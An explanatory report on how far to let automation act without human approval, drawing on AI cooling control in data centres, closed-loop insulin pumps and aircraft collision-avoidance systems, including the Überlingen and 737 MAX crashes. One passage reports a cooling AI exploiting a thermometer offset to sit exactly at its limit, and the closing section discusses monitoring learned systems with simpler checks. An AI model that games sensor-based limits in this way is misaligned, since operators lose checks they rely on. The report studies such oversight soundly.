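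The AI and Trane's controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Under the AI, cooling used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, even though engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand. The AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines were already running near capacity and it had fewer choices.

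Every five minutes, the AI had about a minute to choose values for 12 settings. It generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations, and ten neural networks predicted the results of each one. Where the networks disagreed, the AI assumed a worse outcome. It kept a combination only if

average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict 44°F on average with a spread of 0.5, the combination passes at 44.5. If the spread is 1.5, the sum is 45.5 and the AI rejects it.

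The AI usually took the remaining option with the best energy forecast, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cycles, about 14 times a day, it tried a promising but uncertain one to learn from it. This exploration mattered because Trane's controller had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the settings. The researchers got better results by training only on data from the AI's own control, although they had roughly ten times as much from Trane's controller. That supports Gwern's claim that systems learn more by acting, at least for this task.

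Writing down the limits proved harder than expected. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. When some limits contradicted each other, the AI had no permitted action and control went back to the conventional rules. Other limits forbade things the old controller did routinely. The researchers and Trane had to find and relax these limits during the trials.

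Sensors also caused trouble. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading in the main pipe to exactly 45°F. This saved energy, but it relied on the main thermometer being right. If that thermometer had read too low, the water could have been too warm, and no check based on its reading would have detected the problem.

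The AI didn't control everything. It could switch chillers on and off at most once every two hours, to avoid wearing them out, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so engineers wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run. They also kept the AI from controlling the order in which chillers take turns, which changes only every few weeks. Operators had to flip a switch before the AI could start, and either Trane or the researchers could turn it off if its choices made them uneasy.

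### Slow adoption elsewhere

Other companies have also moved to direct control. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a model has set the airflow at one of the company's data-centre regions since 2021, cutting fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta trained the model in a simulator so that its early mistakes could not overheat any servers. By 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

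Most of the industry is more cautious. For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked 613 operators which decisions they would leave to a properly trained AI. About 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it control settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier.

This shift is slower than Gwern's argument from competition would suggest, perhaps because failures are expensive. Of 77 operators who had suffered a significant outage and estimated its cost, 71% put their most damaging one at $100,000 or more. If the savings were $1,000 a day, one $100,000 outage would cancel out 100 days of them. The operator bears much of that loss, so it has good reason to wait for evidence.

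That evidence is slow to appear. Donnellan and colleagues say that the few organisations with experience of AI built for data centres keep their results to themselves for competitive reasons. Vigilent, which has sold machine-learning cooling controls since 2008, told Smolaks that its product had never caused an outage because the plant switches to full cooling if the AI has a problem, but this is the company's own claim. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, finds that evidence from real deployments still lags behind the algorithms.

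### Why cooling suits direct control

Water and air take time to warm up, so a poor setting doesn't usually overheat a server at once. Google's operators would therefore have had time to approve each change, but there were too many small adjustments for this to be practical. In the example above, each adjustment is worth a few dollars at most, and the AI can correct a slightly poor choice five minutes later.

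Slowness also helps the automatic checks. The main dangers show up in temperatures, pressures and flow rates, which sensors can measure and software can compare with a limit. If a reading passes its limit, the conventional rules that ran the plant before the AI can take over. A false alarm usually just wastes some electricity, so engineers can set the limits cautiously.

Newer data centres may give operators less time to intervene. Computers that train large AI models can go from idle to full power within seconds, while conventional liquid cooling takes three to five minutes to respond. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI cooling controls, says that its system cut this delay to under 10 seconds by tracking the computers' power use instead of waiting for the coolant to warm. It also reports that temperatures overshot their targets by 75–80% less than under well-tuned conventional control. An operator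 couldn't approve settings at that pace, and a veto would often come too late. Automatic limits would have to protect the equipment, including the chips' own ability to slow down when they get too hot.

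## Insulin pumps: dosing by algorithm or by the patient

The evidence on insulin dosing is stronger than Google's cooling figures because it includes randomised trials in which software dosed some patients' insulin and other patients dosed their own with similar equipment.

In type 1 diabetes, the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that moves the sugar glucose from the blood into the cells. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which harms the organs over the years and can lead much sooner to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids. Too much lowers glucose, and a severe low can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death. Many patients wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. Doctors judge glucose control by *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre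 (mg/dL).

### A new dose every five minutes

Without automation, the patient reads the sensor and tells the pump how much insulin to deliver. In a *closed-loop* system, software reads the sensor, predicts where glucose is heading, and raises, lowers or stops the pump's steady background flow of insulin. Some systems also give a "correction" dose when glucose is high. The system from MiniMed, a pump maker, makes adjustments every five minutes without anyone approving them.

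Software that runs every five minutes can change the dose 72 times between midnight and 6 a.m., while a sleeping patient can't change it unless an alarm wakes them. Glucose can fall dangerously low in the meantime, which UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* describes as a common and serious problem. Even when a parent gets up twice a night to test a child's glucose, hours pass between checks.

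Most closed-loop systems are hybrids. The software adjusts insulin on its own between meals, but the patient has to enter each meal so that the pump can deliver a larger dose.

### Six months of closed-loop control

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) followed 168 patients aged 14 to 71 at seven American university centres. They randomly assigned 112 patients to use Control-IQ, a hybrid system from Tandem Diabetes Care. The other 56 had the same kind of sensor and a pump but chose their own doses.

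| Over 26 weeks | Closed loop (112 patients) | Manual dosing (56 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 71% | 59% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 27% | 38% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |
| All reported adverse events | 17 | 2 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, closed-loop patients spent 2.6 more hours a day in range and 13 fewer minutes a day below it. Some of the reduction in lows might not have needed a full closed loop, because some pumps already had a simpler feature that stops insulin automatically when it predicts a low. The comparison group's pumps lacked this feature.

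The closed-loop group reported more adverse events. Nearly all were episodes of high glucose, mostly because the tubing that carries insulin into the body had failed. Brown and colleagues suspect that this group reported more because it had to, as its pump was experimental. They note in support that patients recorded raised ketones, a warning sign of ketoacidosis, on 0.07% of days in the closed-loop group and 0.15% in the other. But closed-loop patients also did fewer finger-prick glucose tests. If they tested their ketones less often too, they would have recorded fewer raised readings for that reason alone.

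Roughly a third of the gain came between midnight and 6 a.m., a quarter of the day. During those hours, closed-loop patients were in range 76% of the time, against 59% for the comparison group. That 17-point gap amounts to about one extra hour in range. During the other 18 hours the gap was 11 points, or about two hours. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

Brown and colleagues attribute this pattern to the algorithm, which aims for lower glucose in the second half of the night. A patient could set a manual pump to do the same, but nobody would be awake to cut the insulin if glucose fell too far. The night-time advantage may also be specific to this trial. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis of seven trials of Control-IQ, found a gain of almost 12 points, similar by day and night. The software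 appears to help even while the patient is awake, perhaps because it can adjust insulin 200 times during the day, which few people would do.

### Software that only recommends doses

Other researchers have tested algorithms that make recommendations and leave people to carry them out. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020), in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*, studied young people who already had pumps and sensors. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a review, reports that the study had 108 participants aged 10 to 21, split equally between two groups. For six months, one group received recommended pump settings from an algorithm and the other received them from physicians. The NextDREAM Consortium (2020), which ran the trial, says the settings changed every three weeks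 and the physicians came from specialised academic diabetes centres.

The algorithm's advice was "non-inferior" to the physicians', meaning that any shortfall in time in range was smaller than a margin the researchers had fixed beforehand. This is an impressive result against specialists, but it is little evidence about letting an algorithm carry out its own advice, because people applied the recommendations in both groups.

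| Group | Who chose the doses or settings | Who applied them |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, closed loop | Software, between meals | Software |
| Brown and colleagues, comparison | Patients | Patients |
| Nimri and colleagues, algorithm | Software | People |
| Nimri and colleagues, comparison | Physicians | People |

Neither trial compares the same algorithm acting and only advising, a comparison that is also missing for Google's cooling. Brown and colleagues changed both who made the dosing decisions and who carried them out, while Nimri and colleagues changed only who made the decisions. Comparing Brown's 11-point gain with Nimri's "non-inferior" result therefore can't show how much benefit is lost by keeping a person involved.

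The pace of the decisions also differed. Changing settings every three weeks means eight or nine decisions in six months, while a five-minute cycle allows about 52,000. Nobody could put that many recommendations to a patient, so a system that gives advice has to work on less frequent decisions, such as setting the pump's usual background rate.

Weekly advice can be useful. Clinicians typically adjust doses only every several months, according to Tyler and Jacobs (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, so weekly advice is much more frequent. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week trial of such advice with 84 adults who injected their insulin. It lowered their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, by 0.40 percentage points more than an ordinary dose calculator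 did. The closed loop lowered it by 0.33 points in Brown's trial, but the adults who received weekly advice had more room to improve because they started with a much higher HbA1c (8.6% against 7.4%).

Advice on individual doses has done less well. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, another review, describes a three-month trial by Bisio et al. that included real-time dosing advice and found no significant gain in time in range. Unsworth et al. tested a program that adapted its meal doses to each patient, and it did no better than an ordinary calculator. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that patients accepted 78.7% of the program's recommendations and 93.5% of the calculator's. The lower acceptance could mean that patients rejected good advice, or that they caught bad advice that a pump would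 have carried out.

### Why patients still announce their meals

Meals are difficult for software to handle, even if it can act every five minutes, because insulin works slowly. Insulin from a pump has to pass from under the skin into the blood, and it usually takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. Sugar from a meal can reach the blood sooner, so MiniMed describes patients taking meal insulin up to 15 minutes before they eat.

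If nobody tells the software about a meal, it can't respond until glucose rises. In *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of 69 studies, Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) find that algorithms typically take 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. If a patient eats at noon, a pump that has been told about the meal can deliver the dose at 11:45. Otherwise it starts between 12:25 and 12:40, which is 40 to 55 minutes later. Cutting the computer's decision time from a second to a millisecond would barely shorten that delay. Adding up the time needed to notice the meal, pass on the information, decide and act also leaves out the time the insulin takes to work, which is the longest part here.

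So a slow person can beat a fast machine, because the person knows about the meal before any sensor could.

Fast decisions can do harm when their effects are slow. If a controller gave 6 units of insulin for a meal and checked again five minutes later, glucose would still be high because the first dose would have barely begun to work. A controller that used only the sensor reading would give another 6 units, and after half an hour it would have given seven doses, or 42 units, which could be fatal. A shorter cycle would make the overdose larger. Insulin systems avoid this by tracking *insulin on board*, the insulin from earlier doses that is still active, and subtracting it from the patient's estimated need.

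Some patients have built their own systems that work without announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAPS, a free algorithm that patients developed, gives small extra doses as soon as glucose starts to climb and lowers the background rate to compensate. For example, if the background rate is 1 unit an hour, the pump could give half a unit at once and then nothing for 30 minutes. The total over the half-hour stays the same, but the insulin starts working earlier. If the rise is a false alarm, the patient has received little or no extra insulin.

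False alarms matter because nobody can remove insulin once a pump has delivered it. Across the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, the median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of the meals it reported were real. For someone who eats three times a day, those rates would mean a missed meal about every three days and a false alarm about every five days. These are rough estimates because the medians come from different sets of studies and a substantial part of the evidence comes from simulated patients.

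### Trials without announcements

CLOSE-IT, the longest trial that Lal and colleagues describe, used an Android version of OpenAPS. Adults with type 1 diabetes announced their meals for 12 weeks, then were randomly assigned to continue or stop doing so for the next 12. By the end, those who had stopped had their glucose in range 66% of the time, against 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true difference could be a loss of up to 6.2 points, nearly an hour and a half a day, or a small gain. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

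For many patients, losing half an hour a day may be worth it to never count carbohydrates again. The loss might be even smaller in ordinary life, because people forget to announce meals or misjudge what they have eaten.

CamDiab and mylife Diabetes Care launched CamAPS Liberty in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on 1 September 2026. In *CamDiab und mylife Diabetes Care läuten eine neue Ära im Diabetesmanagement ein*, they call the resulting system the first commercially available "fully closed loop" and say that nearly 1,200 people had already used the new function. The evidence they have presented is modest. diabetes-news' *Spannende Kongress-Neuigkeiten zu AID-Systemen* (2026) reports that time in range rose by 13% over eight weeks among 26 adults and 12 adolescents in the CLEAR study.

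*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* reports that the adolescents in CLEAR alternated between the fully closed loop and their usual pump, which had no automation. That comparison can show a gain over manual dosing, but not what patients would lose by moving from a hybrid system to one without announcements. MiniMed has tested its Vivera algorithm both with and without announcements, but the feasibility trial that Bellini (2026) describes in *Diabetes Dialogue* had just 24 adults and three-week phases.

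Lal and colleagues point out that even when a system handles meals, users may still have to announce exercise, allow for illness and deal with broken equipment. They add that experts disagree about how much of this a "fully closed" loop should cover. Most patients don't yet have a system that handles meals. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, writes that automated systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise.

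### Limits and faults

Manufacturers cap the insulin that software may give on its own, and the software stops delivery when it predicts low blood sugar. If the sensor fails, the system eventually returns control to the patient. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants left automatic mode an average of 1.2 times a week each. Common causes were patients switching it off, missed calibrations and expired sensors. About a quarter of these exits, roughly one every three weeks per participant, happened overnight, when the patient who had to take over was probably asleep.

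Software faults can send many people back to manual dosing at once. In March 2019, researchers found an error in Control-IQ that could wrongly stop insulin for several hours or give an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. Brown and colleagues suspended the automatic mode, and 33 of their patients dosed by hand for up to four weeks. No serious adverse events occurred. The patients had all trained with the pump, and most had dosed themselves for years, which probably helped. Someone who had grown up with automated dosing might find the change harder.

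Later faults reached far more people. RegDataLab (2025) reproduces a recall notice for 122,958 Tandem pumps whose software could give an unexpected correction dose when paired with a certain sensor. An earlier record from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a different Tandem fault, in which the software could misjudge the trend after a gap in the sensor's signal and deliver too much or too little insulin. Patients who dose by hand also make mistakes, but a software fault can put the same mistake in more than a hundred thousand pumps.

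The deadliest recall among these devices involved human decisions. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave glucose readings that were too low. The FDA explains in *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026) that people who trusted these readings might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay their insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

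A closed-loop pump with the same sensor would also have cut the insulin, so neither arrangement protects against a wrong reading that both rely on. The person has the advantage of a second source of information. The FDA advises patients to check with a blood glucose meter when the sensor doesn't match how they feel.

Pumps can also fail to deliver the dose the software sets. Insulet recalled certain Omnipod 5 pumps because a tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak out before it reached the patient. The software may respond to rising glucose by increasing the dose, but the extra insulin then leaks too. The patient might get an alert, but the FDA warns in *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) that the fault can go unnoticed. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026.

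These counts can't show whether automatic or manual dosing is safer, because they don't include how long people used each device, and an injury "associated with" a fault may have had another cause. They also show that too little insulin can put someone in hospital, so a cap on doses protects against only one kind of dosing error.

### From insulin to broader tasks

Many insulin algorithms are conventional control software without machine learning, so the trials are better evidence about whether software or people should act than about how far to trust an AI system's reasoning. The people in the trials had strong reasons to dose well, but software did better at making frequent small decisions when a sensor measured the result every few minutes.

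An insulin pump can only give more of one drug, less of it, or none, so a manufacturer can set a maximum dose. An AI agent that sends e-mails and changes files has no single quantity to cap, and days may pass before anyone notices that it did the wrong thing. Researchers would also struggle to run an equivalent trial of such an agent, because few office jobs have an agreed score like the "time in range" that doctors and patients accept.

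Rare disasters are hard to measure even for insulin. Brown's closed-loop group had no severe lows in about 56 patient-years. By a standard statistical rule, if an event never happens in n patient-years, its true rate could still be as high as about

3 / n.

For n = 56, that is about five episodes of severe low blood sugar a year per 100 patients. To show that a particular disaster happens less than once in 1,000 patient-years, researchers would need 3,000 patient-years without a case, such as 6,000 patients followed for six months.

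Data from everyday use can supply those numbers. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 people, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points, much as in the trials, but it leaves out anyone who stopped using the system within 12 months. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* reports fewer severe lows and less ketoacidosis than in historical data, but without a randomised comparison group, better sensors or more careful patients could account for some of the difference. For a general-purpose AI agent, the evidence would also go out of date faster, because its developer may replace the underlying model within months and the old model's clean record wouldn't necessarily apply to the new one.

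## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the pilot acts and when the computer does

A poor cooling setting or insulin dose usually takes minutes or hours to do harm. Two airliners ten nautical miles apart can meet in under a minute, and a fighter in a dive can hit the ground in about 15 seconds. Aircraft designers have divided the work between pilot and computer differently. TCAS issues instructions to climb or descend, and the airline pilots fly the manoeuvre. Auto GCAS takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. MCAS, on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down without the pilots' approval and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

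### TCAS: instructions for the pilot to carry out

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the ground, using replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), published by the European air traffic organisation, explains that TCAS gives its warnings according to time, not distance. In its simplest form, the calculation is

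time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed.

Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots have 36 seconds.

The warnings come in two stages. The crew first hears "Traffic, traffic", typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. They should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre. If the danger remains, a *resolution advisory* gives a command such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

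The pilot should switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds. If TCAS then calls for a faster climb or reverses the direction, the pilot has two and a half seconds to respond.

Suppose the command comes 25 seconds before the closest approach. A pilot who responds in five seconds has 20 seconds left to climb or descend, and at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second) the aircraft moves about 500 feet. If the pilot takes 12 seconds, it moves only 325 feet. Both figures are slightly too high, because the aircraft needs a few seconds to reach that rate.

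Many pilots have responded to TCAS more slowly than its designers assumed. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied radar data from the Boston area in 2007 and found that only 13% of responses to climb commands were as prompt and strong as assumed. In 63% of cases the pilots went the right way but too slowly or gently, and in 24% they went the wrong way. Some of those who went the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb.

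Pilots have several reasons to hesitate. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions reluctance to deviate from a controller's clearance and fear of questions from the regulator afterwards. Many commands also seem unnecessary. According to EUROCONTROL, in more than two-thirds of European cases the aircraft were still at least the required distance apart when the command came.

The wording of commands also caused mistakes. An older command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", instructed pilots to climb or descend more slowly. A study of French airspace found 15 cases in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. The current version of TCAS uses "Level off, level off" instead.

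With TCAS, the pilot carries out the computer's advice but isn't there to judge it. Checking the advice uses up the time needed to follow it, and the computer usually has better information than the pilot about where the other aircraft is going.

### Überlingen: two instructions in seven seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

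| Time (UTC) | Warning or instruction | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews: "Traffic, traffic" | The Tupolev crew are already discussing the other aircraft; the Boeing's copilot is away from his seat |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly | The instructor in command tells the pilot to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | The Tupolev pilot pushes the nose down; the Boeing captain begins to descend about two seconds later |
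| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | The Tupolev pilot, who has just eased the descent, steepens it again |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster | The Boeing crew obey |
| 21:35:19 | | The Boeing crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster | The Tupolev keeps descending |
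| 21:35:32 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew discussed the contradiction. Three seconds after the TCAS command, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the command was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS commanded a faster climb, but the crew kept descending.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either instruction would have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same one. Both aircraft began at about 36,000 feet and collided some 1,100 feet lower. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev followed the controller, they would have passed roughly 1,100 feet apart. The gap would have been at least as large if the Tupolev had ignored both instructions and stayed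 level while the Boeing followed TCAS.

The controller didn't know about the TCAS commands because the system had no automatic link to his screen. He was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alarm 128 seconds before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone. After the Tupolev began to descend, the Zurich controller thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft.

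The rules were also ambiguous. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but elsewhere described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised using it in a simulator. The BFU believed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

A similar conflict had occurred over Japan in January 2001. A Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb, while the other crew followed their own TCAS command to descend. The pilots avoided a collision by swerving at the last moment, and the manoeuvres injured 100 people.

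### New rules and a slow software fix

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS commands even if a controller tells them otherwise. International rules now require this, except where obeying would endanger the aircraft. The pilot tells the controller "Unable, TCAS RA", and from then on the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Controllers still learn of TCAS commands mainly from that radio call, although some countries now show the commands automatically on controllers' screens.

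The software also had a weakness. TCAS could already reverse its commands if one crew wasn't complying, and could have issued the Boeing a climb command, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met that condition.

Engineers proposed a correction in 2004, and Lincoln Laboratory helped to test it (Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). Europe has required the corrected version on larger aircraft since December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision. EUROCONTROL counts eight other cases of the same weakness in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

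### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

In 2009, Airbus introduced an autopilot on the A380 that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre itself. The pilots supervise instead of flying the manoeuvre, and they can disconnect the autopilot. It was meant to correct late, weak and wrong responses by pilots, as well as excessive ones, which can send an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft. Airbus also offers a function that slows a climb or descent near the assigned altitude when there is traffic nearby. Most TCAS commands occur within 2,000 feet of levelling off, so this should prevent some unnecessary ones.

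The autopilot can help only if it is on. In the same second that TCAS told the Tupolev crew at Überlingen to climb, they switched off the part of the autopilot that controlled climb and descent. An Airbus crew flying by hand would get guidance on their instruments but would still have to follow it themselves. This automation can prevent a slow response, but it can't resolve whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller.

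### Auto GCAS: taking control at the last moment

A fighter pilot may be unable to respond at all. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make the pilot pass out, and a pilot focused on a target may not notice the ground approaching. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

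The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft could still recover, using the aircraft's position and movement, a stored map of the terrain, and a model of how the aircraft can manoeuvre. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, when a crash is imminent, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

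Nobody could approve this manoeuvre in time. In one rescue described by the pilots' blog Fighter Sweep, the system took over from a student at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. That is about 1,100 feet a second, so the aircraft would have travelled 5,500 feet in the five seconds that TCAS allows pilots to respond. The student had passed out, and Lockheed Martin says he regained consciousness during the recovery and helped pull the aircraft up.

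Waiting also avoids interfering with fighter pilots who are flying low on purpose. A system that warns early can't distinguish a planned low pass from a fatal mistake, but by the last possible moment, a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so. Engineers at NASA and the US Air Force therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, don't impede the pilot, and then prevent collisions.

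The reason for the order is that false alarms could easily outnumber rescues. Suppose the software checks for danger once a second on a 90-minute flight, or 5,400 times, and wrongly takes over once in every 100,000 checks. That would cause an unwanted 5 g pull about once every 18 flights. A fleet making 120,000 flights a year would have nearly 6,500 unwanted pulls and a few real rescues. Pilots would turn the system off, and some of the pulls could be dangerous, for example in close formation.

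Auto GCAS has a good record. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals may date from different times. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of these ground collisions. A count of rescues alone can't support that figure, which also depends on how many crashes the system fails to stop.

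### MCAS: one sensor and repeated commands

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s. In some conditions this made the nose rise more easily as the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) increased. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If a sensor showed a high angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

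The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's original design let MCAS act only at high g-forces and limited each movement of the tail to 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, it dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger a much larger movement.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. It moved the tail for a little over nine seconds, and if the pilot corrected this with the electric switches on the control column, it could start again five seconds later. If a pilot reversed 2 degrees of every 2.5-degree movement, after five rounds the tail would be 2.5 degrees further towards nose-down than at the start, even though the pilot had responded every time.

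Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and start correcting it within about four seconds, during which the tail moves only about 1.1 degrees. The US House transport committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

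Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. One sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric controls for the tail, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the incorrectly calibrated sensor.

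Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then regulators had told pilots to use the cut-out switches, and the crew did so. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the tail, leaving only a hand wheel, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew couldn't turn the wheel. The electric system then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

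Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated nose-down commands. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including controlling their speed. Both points can be true, but an override that works only if a crew dealing with several alarms also controls the speed correctly offers much less protection than it appears to.

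In November 2020, the US regulator allowed the aircraft to fly again with a revised MCAS. The revised system compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### What makes an override workable

Both Auto GCAS and the original MCAS acted without the pilot's permission and gave the pilot a way to intervene, but they differed in almost every other way.

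| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A predicted crash that the pilot has almost no time left to avoid | A high angle reading in manual flight with flaps up |
| Information used | Navigation data, a terrain map and aircraft performance | One sensor at a time |
| Action | One recovery from each predicted crash | Repeated movements of the tail |
| Effect of a false alarm | A sudden climb | A push towards the ground |
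| Override | A function that the pilot knows about | Switches that also removed the pilot's electric control |

An override works only if the pilots know that the automation exists and can tell that it is causing the problem. The Lion Air crew had a switch that could have saved them, but they had no description of the system it would disable.

They also need time to use it. Designers should measure how much time by testing people who aren't expecting the failure, with all the alarms that would accompany it. A fast human response is less necessary with Auto GCAS because its errors usually take the aircraft away from the ground.

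Pilots must still be able to control the aircraft after they switch the automation off. Google's cooling system meets the equivalent condition by returning the plant to conventional rules. On the Ethiopian flight, the switches stopped MCAS but left the tail in a dangerous position that the crew couldn't correct by hand. The override must also last, because a person who has to override the system again every few seconds may eventually fail to do so.

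Extra sensors need to be as independent of each other as Google's two layers of checks, and the software needs to respond sensibly when their readings conflict. Auto GCAS could still miscalculate the aircraft's height if its position data or map were wrong. TCAS can't detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Brazil after one aircraft's transponder stopped working without the crew noticing, and 154 people died.

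### ACAS X and learned systems

TCAS, Auto GCAS and MCAS mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, and none learned its behaviour from examples. The findings about time, sensors and overrides should still apply to learned systems, because a pilot needs the same few seconds to react whatever software the aircraft uses.

Test results carry over less easily. By the 3/n rule used for insulin trials, 1,670 recoveries without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 0.2%, but only in conditions like the tests. Engineers can read the written rules and test close to each threshold. A neural network may have no visible thresholds, and retraining it can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. One answer is to have a simple system like Auto GCAS monitor a complex one, as in the run time assurance that Hobbs and Li describe. Auto GCAS already does this for human pilots, whose behaviour engineers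 cannot verify.

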